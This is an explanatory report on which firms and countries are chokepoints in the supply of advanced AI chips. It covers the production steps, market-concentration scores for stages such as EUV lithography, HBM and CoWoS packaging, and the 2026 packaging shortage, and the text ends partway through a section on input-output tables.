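# Which firms and countries are chokepoints in the supply of advanced AI chips, and how well we can know

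## How an advanced AI chip is made and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

An AI chip is an integrated circuit specialised for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's graphics processing unit (GPU). Another is Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which handles a narrower range of calculations. Data centres link thousands of these chips. No company makes an AI chip on its own. The United States is strong in chip design and design software, Taiwan in fabrication, South Korea in memory, and Japan in wafers and chemicals. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns.

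The word "chokepoint" began as a military term, as Eiki Tagami notes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* (2025), and writers now apply it to almost anything scarce or foreign. It is more useful to limit the term to a supplier whose product buyers need and cannot replace within the period that matters, or a country that can command such a supplier. Whether a firm fits this definition depends on what it contributes, so it helps to follow one chip through production first.

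### From design to finished module

Nvidia's Rubin is one example of an accelerator, a processor module for AI work. It has 336 billion transistors on two dies (single rectangles of processed silicon), according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis describes the dies as reticle-sized, meaning about as big as a printing machine can expose at once, with eight stacks of memory alongside.

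Rubin started as a list of requirements. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the next steps. Designers turn the requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software from suppliers such as Synopsys to translate the model into a physical blueprint. They also need a "process design kit" from the fabrication plant, or fab, which comes much later in the chain. The kit contains the information they need to design for one of the fab's production processes, so a design fits one fab's process from the beginning. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

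Meanwhile, a company such as Shin-Etsu Chemical makes the wafers. It grows silicon in furnaces, slices it into thin discs, typically 300 millimetres across, and polishes them. The wafers have to be extremely pure and smooth, since contamination ruins chips.

The designer's finished files go to a mask shop. A photomask works like a stencil for one layer of the chip, though it doesn't quite match the pattern it prints because it compensates for the way light bends on its way to the wafer. Mask makers write the pattern with light or electron beams and inspect it for defects. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates Rubin, has its own mask shops.

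Once the fab has wafers and masks, machines coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical from firms such as JSR, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses ASML's machines. EUV light is hard to make. Tagami describes a laser that fires 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma at 500,000 degrees. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and reaches the wafer via mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, according to freeCodeCamp's guide to chipmaking, so ASML also depends on its own suppliers.

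Lithography leaves a pattern of gaps in the resist. Etching machines then cut that pattern into the material underneath, and deposition machines lay down the next film of metal or insulator. Lam Research sells both. Other tools polish the surface flat, clean it, and implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The cycle then repeats with another mask. After hundreds of steps, the wafer carries transistors with layers of wiring above them.

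TSMC runs that loop, and it needs all of the tools at once. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, stresses that the toolmakers complement one another and can't replace one another, so a fab missing even one class of machine can't produce. Marciniak also cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to which semiconductor production can involve more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

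Memory is made on a separate production line. SK hynix, for example, stacks several memory dies and joins them with vertical connections that run through the silicon. The resulting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits right beside the processor because a large AI model has to move data in and out of memory very fast.

Advanced packaging connects the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Machines cut the finished wafers into dies, and TSMC sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with wiring dense enough to carry the data between them. TSMC calls the technique CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The substrate is the base that connects the package to the circuit board, and firms such as Ibiden of Japan supply it.

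Chips are tested both before and after packaging, on equipment from firms such as Advantest. The early test matters because one bad part can ruin the whole package, and Rubin's package combines two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts had a 99 percent chance of being sound and assembly added no faults, about 90 percent of the modules would work (0.99 to the tenth power). The other 10 percent would waste good dies and memory. The final test runs the packaged chip at extreme temperatures and voltages to expose early failures.

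The research group Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

Almost every firm in that story looks indispensable, which makes it hard to set priorities. A Hoover Institution working group writes in *Critical Conditions* that "if everything is critical, nothing is," and adds that companies seeking subsidies or trade protection have good reason to exaggerate how critical their products are. It is better to ask separate questions about each input.

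**Is the input necessary?** Cost is a poor guide here. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the inputs to AI, explains why with a standard result. Write *C* for the unit cost of a product, *p* for the price of one input, and θ for the share of the cost that goes to that input. Then

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = θ

A one percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). If its price doubled and nothing else changed, the component cost would rise by about two-thirds. An input that accounts for a thousandth of the cost could rise tenfold in price and add less than one percent. But if that input disappears, nobody can make the product at any price. Akimitsu's example is gallium,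 a metal that comes almost entirely from China and accounts for a negligible part of the cost of the chips that contain it. The danger is losing the supply, which may be hard to foresee from past prices.

Whether an input is necessary also depends on how one describes it. CoWoS comes from TSMC, so it easily passes a test for few suppliers. A modern AI chip needs some kind of dense packaging, because conventional packaging can't connect memory and processor densely enough. That packaging doesn't strictly have to be CoWoS, since Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) does a similar job without the large interposer. It is harder to establish how fast a designer could switch from one to the other.

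**Do only a few firms or countries supply it?** Server assembly fails this test. An accelerator can't be used without a board and a server around it, but Hon Hai, Quanta, Wiwynn and Wistron all do this work. EUV machines pass because they have only one supplier. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, points to wafer bonders and ion implanters as less famous tools that also come from very few countries. That is a reason to look at them more closely, but it isn't enough to make their makers chokepoints.

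**Does replacing the supplier take longer than buyers can wait?** This depends on whether qualifying another supplier or building new capacity takes longer than buyers' inventories last. In advanced fabrication, it does. A designer that lost access to TSMC could not send the same files to Samsung, because the blueprint fits TSMC's process. It would have to redo at least the physical part of a year-long design job. The OECD's *The chip landscape* also finds limited scope for moving production between fabs.

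Gallium passes the other tests for a chokepoint but fails the one on how long replacement takes, at least for some buyers. China supplies nearly all of it, and the Chinese government can stop exports. But Krishnan estimates in *How to Score Economic Security* that roughly 40 percent of American gallium consumption goes into power devices outside defence, such as those in car chargers and consumer electronics. Manufacturers of these devices could switch to silicon carbide or accept somewhat worse performance within months. Gallium may be irreplaceable in other products, so the test has to be applied separately to each use of an input.

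Trade statistics can mislead on this point because they record whom buyers chose in the past, and those choices may reflect habit or preference as well as real constraint. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) singles out this risk. A supplier can also be a chokepoint over one year but not over ten because, as Marciniak notes, a cut-off hurts at once but then encourages stockpiling, substitution and new factories.

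Whether a government can command the supplier matters only when the concern is coercion, rather than an accident or a natural disaster such as an earthquake. Krishnan's proposed index for the United States requires more than the ability to coerce. It counts an input as a chokepoint only if one country or small bloc provides over 40 percent of world supply, the dominant supplier is a strategic competitor, and there are fewer than three qualified alternatives, with switching times above 12 months. Under this test, a mineral that the United States imports almost entirely from Canada is concentrated but not a chokepoint, because Canada is an ally with no credible motive for coercion.

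That is sensible for setting a budget, but it mixes what a government could do with what it would want to do. Krishnan has to set aside "recent tensions in 2026" for the Canadian example to work, which suggests that motives can change faster than mines and fabs. The approach also makes the list depend on who draws it up. From Beijing's point of view, the strategic competitor is the United States, and ASML sits in the territory of an American ally. It seems cleaner to establish first who can give the order, and then to ask separately how likely they are to give it.

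Two governments may have power over the same supplier, one because it hosts the head office and the other because it hosts a factory. *Where is the chokepoint?* (Inomata, Hisamitsu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Nexperia, a car-chip maker with its head office in the Netherlands, a Chinese owner and a large factory in Guangdong. The Dutch government seized control of the company in September 2025. Nexperia then suspended exports to its major customers under strong directives from the Chinese government.

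### Chokepoints and capacity bottlenecks

A capacity bottleneck is a stage whose output currently falls short of demand, whether or not one supplier dominates it. AI chips have had several in quick succession. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS packaging went to the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. That shortage eased as TSMC added capacity, but memory then ran short during 2025. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

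Logic wafers limited supply less. The four designers used only about 11 percent of the leading-edge supply, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs instead of waiting for new fabs. Outbidding them will get harder as chips like Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes and AI takes a larger share of that supply.

The bottleneck moved from packaging to memory in about a year, but the list of suppliers stayed the same. TSMC was no easier to replace as a packager after the shortage than during it, and ASML would still be a chokepoint in a year when it delivered every machine on time. Electricity is a bottleneck but not a chokepoint, because no firm or foreign state dominates its supply. A new power plant in the United States now typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, and Akimitsu treats power as a binding constraint on new data centres.

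A shortage can turn an ordinary supplier into a chokepoint for as long as the shortage lasts, and counting suppliers won't show this. Three companies make HBM, and a buyer who lost one of them could normally turn to the other two. When all three have sold their output in advance, the other two could do little to help.

### How states exploit central positions

The standard account of how governments use such positions is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks make countries depend on one another unequally. This challenges an older liberal view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that mutual dependence blunts attempts at coercion. Economic networks tend to grow around hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections, users go where other users are, and central firms learn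 more than peripheral ones. Once a hub exists, any single firm finds it very hard to leave. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, not statecraft, but most ended up in rich countries, above all the United States.

A state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other countries' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to avoid depending on a New York competitor's system. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and the United States and its allies could, as long as they agreed, collect information from it and cut others off.

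Besides jurisdiction over a hub, a state needs domestic laws and institutions that let it order the hub to cut off access. Farrell and Newman use the internet as a contrasting case. Much of its traffic and many of its dominant companies are in the United States, and American authorities can make those companies hand over information. But when Farrell and Newman wrote, the authorities had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off from the network.

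Farrell and Newman's argument mostly carries over to chips, but it needs some adjustment. They developed it for finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as an area where something similar seems to be happening. They formally describe a hub as a node with many ties to others. SWIFT fits that description, but ASML doesn't, at least for EUV machines, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and so have a use for one. Tagami lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SK hynix as examples. ASML would look minor if we only counted its customers, but it is important because of what those customers make and because they can't buy the machines anywhere else.

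Researchers have therefore tried different ways to find chokepoints. One is to measure market shares, which show whether there are few suppliers but not how long it would take to replace one.

Which firms are central in the network of buyers and sellers depends heavily on what "central" means. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic are among the firms that dominate by centrality. When it orders companies by who supplies whom, TSMC, Broadcom and several providers of computing infrastructure rise to the top. The paper warns that all these rankings are skewed, because the network was assembled from incomplete public data and the search started from the large model developers.

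The remaining question is which supplier's loss would do the most harm. This is closest to what a government or a buyer wants to know, but it is the hardest to answer because it requires estimating the effects on the supplier's customers, and on their customers, before anyone could adapt. In 2007 an earthquake in Niigata damaged a single supplier, the piston-ring maker Riken, and Toyota had to suspend work at all its factories. The amount Toyota spent on piston rings would not have predicted such a large disruption.

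## Market shares and concentration at each stage of production

Most searches for chokepoints begin with market shares. Research firms publish them every quarter, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The usual way to boil a list of shares down to one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American competition authorities use when they review mergers. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for each supplier's share of the market, as a fraction. Then

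HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. One firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5 percent each add only 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. In 2023, the US antitrust authorities lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800. They chose that threshold for judging mergers, and there is no reason to think that supply suddenly becomes unsafe at 1,800.

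On this scale, Akimitsu scores usage of the leading AI models at about 1,150 and cloud computing at 1,410. The stages of chipmaking score higher, with design software at 2,030, HBM at 4,174, advanced packaging at 8,100 and EUV machines at about 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises further up the supply chain, and that regulators and the public mostly worry about the companies that build the models.

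### Checking the scores

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so the EUV concentration score is the maximum, 10,000. Akimitsu gives TSMC 90 percent of the packaging market, for a score of 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. Each score is a minimum because Akimitsu squares only the shares of named suppliers. In packaging, counting the other suppliers would add at most 100 points, even if one rival held the remaining 10 percent.

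HBM takes one more step, because three firms hold the entire market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 57 percent, Samsung 22 and Micron 21 for the last quarter of 2025:

10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²) = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

That is exactly Akimitsu's figure, but it was already out of date by mid-2026. In the second quarter, SK hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (rounded), for a score of 3,913. A year earlier, the same three companies had 64, 15 and 21 percent respectively, for a score of 4,762. Over that year, the market went from being as concentrated as one with 2.1 equal-sized firms to being as concentrated as one with 2.6.

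Some of that movement may have little to do with production capacity. Counterpoint ranks companies in the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory chip used to build HBM, by revenue, so their shares shift with prices. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* reports that SK hynix's DRAM revenue rose 214 percent in a year while its share fell from 39 percent to 26. Prices of ordinary DRAM had surged, HBM prices had fallen, and SK hynix sold more HBM than its rivals and had signed long-term contracts early. The decline is therefore weak evidence that buyers have become less dependent on SK hynix.

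The shares are also less certain than they look. Lapedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, reported Counterpoint's first HBM figures for the third quarter of 2025 as 57, 22 and 21 percent, which Counterpoint has since revised slightly to 56, 23 and 21. The figures for the Chinese memory maker CXMT differ more. Herald Business, citing Counterpoint's August release, gave it 7 percent of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, while Counterpoint's September table lists 10 percent. For HBM, Kim, in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, put Micron's share in the mid-teens in June 2026, several points below Counterpoint's number.

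The score of 2,030 for design software also checks out, with a similar caveat. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) gives 2024 market shares of 31 percent for Synopsys, 30 percent for Cadence and 13 percent for Siemens, which produce that score. A later forecast for 2025, in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025), puts Cadence first with 32 percent and raises the score slightly, to 2,093. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three companies' combined share at over 85 percent, compared with TrendForce's 74 or 75 percent. If they split 85 percent in the same proportions as in 2024, the score would be about 2,680. Part of the gap may arise because the primer counts Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that Synopsys bought in 2025, as part of Synopsys.

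Only the packaging figure is hard to confirm. Akimitsu attributes the 90 percent to TrendForce, but TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), which is about the packaging shortage, gives no share for TSMC. The nearest comparison is from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news firm. It expected about 8 percent of high-end AI accelerators in 2025 to use "CoWoS-like" packaging from firms other than TSMC, which would leave TSMC with roughly 92 percent. For 2026, it forecast that other firms would have 28 percent of the capacity. That would leave TSMC with 72 percent and a concentration score of at least 5,184, almost 3,000 points below Akimitsu's.

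Akimitsu grades how reliable each number is using four tiers. A *measured* figure comes from a primary count or an official statistic, such as the US Geological Survey's country shares for gallium. A *derived* figure is calculated from measured ones, such as the index for a mineral's production. A *modeled* figure is a documented estimate with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. A *proxy* is a substitute with a known gap, such as cloud companies' revenue used in place of their installed computing capacity.

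The tiers are a good idea, but they are in the paper's companion dashboard, not next to the numbers in the paper's tables. The tables therefore list gallium's 9,804 and packaging's 8,100 without showing that the first rests on government statistics and the second on a market researcher's estimate. Akimitsu concedes in a discussion of limitations that several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates and that none has the authority of the official mineral data.

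### The less famous inputs

Concentration in fabrication tools needs to be measured separately for each type of tool, because a fab can't etch a wafer with a deposition machine. Akimitsu reports the tools as a single market in which the top five firms have 70 percent. If those five were equal in size, they would contribute only 980 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which looks like healthy competition.

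The Supply Chain Explorer, an online map from ETO, covers 274 companies and shades each input according to how few countries supply it. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin used it to look for concentrated inputs that get less press coverage, and found many. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96 percent of the "tracks" that coat wafers with the photoresist an EUV machine needs to print a pattern. Two other Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, supply 91 percent of the electron-beam tools that draw patterns without a mask. American firms supply all of the electrochemical coating tools and 90 percent of the tools for rapid thermal processing, which fabs use at several points in production.

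A high score in this kind of search doesn't show that an input is limiting production. EV Group of Austria has 83 percent of the market for wafer bonders, which join one wafer to another, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany has 13 percent, for a concentration score of 7,058. That is far above the score for HBM, yet a shortage of HBM is limiting the supply of AI chips, and nobody reports a shortage of wafer bonders. The Explorer partly makes up for this with notes on each input's value and complexity. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, but the Explorer describes them as relatively simple, and five other countries already make them. Lin infers that those countries could expand production if they had to.

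The Explorer's data dates from around 2021. Lin expected no dramatic changes in an update, which seems reasonable for machines that take years to develop, though China has been working hard to replace foreign tools.

The packaging substrate under an AI chip consists of layers of wiring with an insulating film between them. The leading film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. GII Research, which sells market reports, quotes Ajinomoto's claim that it supplies more than 95 percent of the insulating film for high-performance chips. That share would mean a concentration score above 9,025, though the figure deserves some caution because it comes from the company itself. Substrates also contain glass cloth, and Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) names the "T-glass" made by Nittobo, also of Japan, as one of the critical bottlenecks in the supply chain.

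The table lists these shares. Scores marked "at least" leave out suppliers whose shares are unknown, and a dash means there is no share from which to calculate a score.

| Stage | Leading firms | Leading countries | HHI by firm | HHI by country | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Akimitsu, 2026 |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, nearly alone at 3 nm | Taiwan 92% | – | at least 8,464 | TrendForce, 2026; Akimitsu, from a 2021 report |
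| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea 83%, United States 18% | 3,913 | 7,213 | Counterpoint Research, second quarter of 2026 |
| Packaging for AI chips | TSMC 72% or 90% | Mainly Taiwan | at least 5,184 or 8,100 | – | DIGITIMES, forecast for 2026; Akimitsu, 2025 |
| Design software | Cadence 32%, Synopsys 30%, Siemens 13% | United States 96% | at least 2,093 | at least 9,216 | TrendForce, forecast for 2025; Lin, about 2021 |
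| Photoresist tracks | Screen and Tokyo Electron 96% | Japan 96% | – | at least 9,216 | Lin, about 2021 |
| Wafer bonders | EV Group 83%, SUSS MicroTec 13% | Austria 83%, Germany 13% | at least 7,058 | at least 7,058 | Lin, about 2021 |
| Silicon wafers | Top five firms 90% | – | – | – | Akimitsu, 2025 |
| Photoresist | JSR and others | – | – | – | – |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto over 95% | Japan over 95% | over 9,025 | over 9,025 | GII Research, quoting Ajinomoto |
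| Glass cloth | Nittobo | Japan | – | – | Yole Group, 2026 |
| Gallium | – | China 99% | – | 9,804 | Akimitsu, 2025 |

Taiwan's 92 percent share of leading-edge logic is the least reliable of the well-known market-share figures. Akimitsu lists it among market figures for 2025 but cites a report from 2021. TSMC has since started mass production at one fab in Arizona, and a second should follow in 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US*. Taiwan surely still dominates, but the 92 percent figure is too old to quote as current.

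### Counting firms or counting countries

Design software looks only mildly concentrated by firm but almost completely concentrated by country. The firm-level figure is useful for judging the risk that Synopsys raises its prices, but not the risk of an American export ban. Cadence would be no alternative to Synopsys under a ban, because the US government can give orders to both. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling to China without a licence. The order applied to Siemens even though its parent company is German.

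Akimitsu's gradient mixes these two ways of counting. It scores the downstream stages, models and the cloud, by firm and the minerals upstream by country. Akimitsu acknowledges the switch and also gives a score by country for AI models. Leading models scored about 5,539 in 2026 when grouped by the developer's home country, against around 500 when grouped by developer. So part of the rise from 1,150 for models to 9,804 for gallium comes from changing the unit. Concentration probably does rise upstream, since packaging and lithography also score high by firm, but the rise is less steep than the scores suggest, and wafers and the broad market for fabrication tools don't fit the pattern very well.

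Assigning a firm to a country isn't straightforward either. The table counts Micron as American because its headquarters are in the United States. Kim reports that Micron is speeding up a new memory plant in Taiwan and will package HBM in Singapore from 2027. Both an earthquake in Taiwan and an American export rule would affect the Taiwanese plant's output, so the right country depends on which risk the reader is assessing.

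### Why a cheap input can still be dangerous

A concentration score doesn't measure how much damage a supplier could do. Akimitsu's cost-share result provides a partial measure. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. For a large price rise, this proportional increase is an upper limit, because the maker may be able to use less of the input or substitute another.

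According to Taiwanese press reports cited in Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*, TSMC may raise the price of its CoWoS packaging by up to 20 percent. HBM makes up about two-thirds of the component cost of a leading AI chip, and logic, packaging and everything else make up the remaining third. Even if packaging accounted for that whole third, the increase would add less than 7 percent to the chip's component cost.

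As with gallium, a shortage is a greater danger than a higher price. According to the same Czech report, the wait for CoWoS has grown to eight months. A chip designer can absorb a 7 percent cost increase, but paying more won't shorten the wait unless another customer gives up its place.

Concentration and cost share are independent, so it helps to look at both. Gallium has a very high concentration score but a negligible cost share, so the things to watch are stocks and export licences (China has already restricted exports). HBM has a lower score but a large cost share, so its buyers have to worry about price as well as supply.

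A high score also doesn't guarantee that a supplier can charge what it likes. Digital Today quotes Ajinomoto's Nakamura warning that raising prices too far could encourage others to develop technologies that avoid the company's film, even though Ajinomoto supplies over 95 percent of it and it costs little compared with the chip above it. That isn't imminent. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects glass to enter chip packaging by 2028 but to work alongside the film rather than replace it.

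### What counts as advanced packaging

TSMC's share of packaging depends on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so its share of CoWoS is close to 100 percent almost by definition, except for the steps it outsources to partners. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) describes TSMC outsourcing a growing part of the work to ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, including the step that mounts the assembled dies on the substrate. A chip can therefore count towards TSMC's share even though another company finished it.

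If the market includes similar processes from other firms, TSMC's share falls to 72 percent in DIGITIMES's forecast. If it includes all advanced packaging, the share falls much further. Intel, Sony, Samsung, YMTC and SK hynix all rank ahead of TSMC in Yole's ranking for 2024, which Signal Integrity Journal reports. With five larger rivals, TSMC can have at most a sixth of the market, so it would contribute fewer than 280 points to the index, compared with 8,100 in Akimitsu's version.

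Memory has the same problem to a lesser degree. The concentration index for all DRAM was about 2,750 in the second quarter of 2026, well below the 3,913 for HBM. The leader also differs, with Samsung first in DRAM overall and SK hynix first in HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives third-quarter DRAM shares of 38 percent for Samsung, 29 for SK hynix, 21 for Micron and 9 for CXMT.

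Akimitsu answers that each market in the paper stops at the physical step where substitution becomes hard, so a high score reflects the technology rather than an arbitrary boundary. The principle is right, and it rules out Yole's broad market, most of which is no use for packaging AI chips. But it doesn't settle whether Intel's EMIB belongs in the same market as CoWoS, because that depends on how much time the buyer has. According to TrendForce, chip companies finalise most designs one to three years ahead. For a chip that goes into production next month, the relevant market is CoWoS, and TSMC has nearly all of it. A chip whose design starts today could use EMIB or one of TrendForce's other examples, which are ASE's FOCoS and the FOEB process from ASE's subsidiary SPIL.

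Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether buyers would switch suppliers after a small but lasting price rise. For chokepoints, the test should be whether buyers could switch if they lost the supply entirely, and how soon. The two tests can define different markets. For example, a chip designer might be willing to move its next chip from TSMC to Intel to save 10 percent, but still be unable to ship this year's chip without TSMC.

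The boundary also depends on the buyer. The 28 percent that DIGITIMES attributes to companies other than TSMC includes SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company with orders from Huawei. Nvidia can't use capacity that packages Huawei's chips, so TSMC's share of the capacity available to Nvidia is higher than 72 percent.

### The packaging shortage of 2026

In 2025, DIGITIMES thought a packaging shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely because it expected American export restrictions to reduce accelerator sales to China, and TSMC, Amkor and SJ Semiconductor were all expanding. It forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

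TSMC has apparently done much better than that. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, relaying reports in the Taiwanese press, puts its capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even so, Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that Nvidia and other chip companies couldn't get enough. Epoch AI estimated that the packaging shortage eased during 2025, whereas TrendForce says CoWoS has been in short supply continuously since 2023 and expects only slight relief by 2027. The two may disagree about 2025, but there is little doubt that CoWoS is short in 2026.

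Buyers looked for other suppliers. "Everyone is looking for a solution outside TSMC," said D K Tsai, chairman of the Taiwanese packaging firm Powertech, in The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*. According to the same article, Nvidia is putting billions of dollars into new CoWoS capacity at SPIL, though the claim comes from one unnamed executive, and Nvidia didn't comment.

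World Journal's *台積CoWoS爆單 英特爾支援 打破生態系慣例* reported in August that an Intel plant in Malaysia had taken on some of the later steps of CoWoS. The evidence is indirect. About $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, where analysts think only Intel could attach that much memory to processors. TSMC's chief executive has welcomed additional suppliers, which makes sense because every chip that someone else packages still needs a wafer from TSMC.

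Amkor's role is more certain because there is a contract. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor announced a 10-year agreement under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. This would help if an earthquake or blockade cut off Taiwan. TSMC's own packaging plants are all there, so it currently has to fly wafers from Arizona across the Pacific to package them. UDN's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠英特爾受惠訂單外溢* reports that TSMC's first American packaging plant will open before 2029. Amkor would look like TSMC's competitor on a chart of market shares, but under this agreement TSMC is its customer. A chip designer that had fallen out with TSMC, or that a government had cut off from it, therefore couldn't count on this capacity.

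TSMC ran out of capacity to package AI chips, so orders went to other firms, which lowered TSMC's share and the concentration score. Anyone following only the score would have concluded that the supply of packaging was getting safer, even though customers were waiting eight months for it that year.

Suppliers' market shares also don't show which buyers will run short. Nvidia and Google faced the same suppliers with the same market shares, but TrendForce says that Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, CoWoS capacity, HBM, substrates and even T-glass in advance, while delays in securing key components held back Google's growth.

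### How quickly others can enter

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on who else could soon supply the market, which current shares don't show. Packaging is much easier to enter than lithography. TrendForce points out that CoWoS doesn't need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each, and requires less capital per unit of capacity than leading-edge fabrication. Intel and its substrate suppliers aim to have EMIB-T, the newest version of EMIB, in volume production in 2027.

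TecnoAndroid reports analysts' estimates that Intel's EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. TSMC should reach 260,000 by the end of 2028. Even if Intel dropped all its own customers, it could replace only about a sixth of TSMC's output. By then Intel will be a credible second source for particular chips, perhaps Google's or Amazon's, but not for the whole industry.

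Gallium, by contrast, has a near-maximum concentration score of 9,804, but there is a fairly clear way for other producers to enter the market. The metal is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Akimitsu notes that Western refiners handle about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it, and cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc processing could yield five times current production. This would require extra equipment at existing plants but no new mines. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, so the score largely reflects which producers stayed in an unprofitable business. EUV machines score only slightly higher, but they have no former makers who could resume production.

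CXMT is the most likely entrant in memory. Neil Shah of Counterpoint says in Herald Business that a key question is how much of the money from CXMT's stock market listing will go into expanding HBM. CXMT has no share of HBM in Counterpoint's figures, so the concentration index for HBM would be the same whether the company was one year or ten years from entering the market.

New suppliers can also depend on the same materials as the old ones. EMIB places its silicon bridges inside the substrate, and CoWoS modules sit on a substrate too. A designer that moves from TSMC to Intel reduces its dependence on TSMC but probably still needs Ajinomoto's film for the substrate. World Journal reports that substrates are now so scarce that some of Intel's customers have paid for them in advance, and Ajinomoto's next factory won't open until 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials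 Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Even accurate market shares for packaging don't show this shared dependence, because Ajinomoto is in a different market.

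## Ranking countries with trade data and input-output tables

Input-output tables record how much each industry in each country buys from every other, so economists can trace a product's dependencies back through its suppliers and their suppliers. The results are by country, which is useful to a government worried about an earthquake in Taiwan or an export ban in China.

### Tracing a server back to its packaging

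Each row of the table is a seller, such as Taiwan's electronics industry, and each column is a buyer, such as German carmaking. Economists divide each purchase by the buyer's total output to get the coefficient matrix, *A*. If server makers spend 30 cents on chips for every dollar of servers they sell, the entry in the chip row and server column is 0.30.

Let *X* be the output of every industry and *Y* the part that goes to final uses, such as household spending and investment. Industries use up *AX* of one another's output along the way, so *X* = *AX* + *Y*. Solving for *X* gives

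*X* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The term (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. It equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on, which is easier to picture. The first term stands for the finished goods, the second for the inputs to those goods, and the third for the inputs to the inputs.

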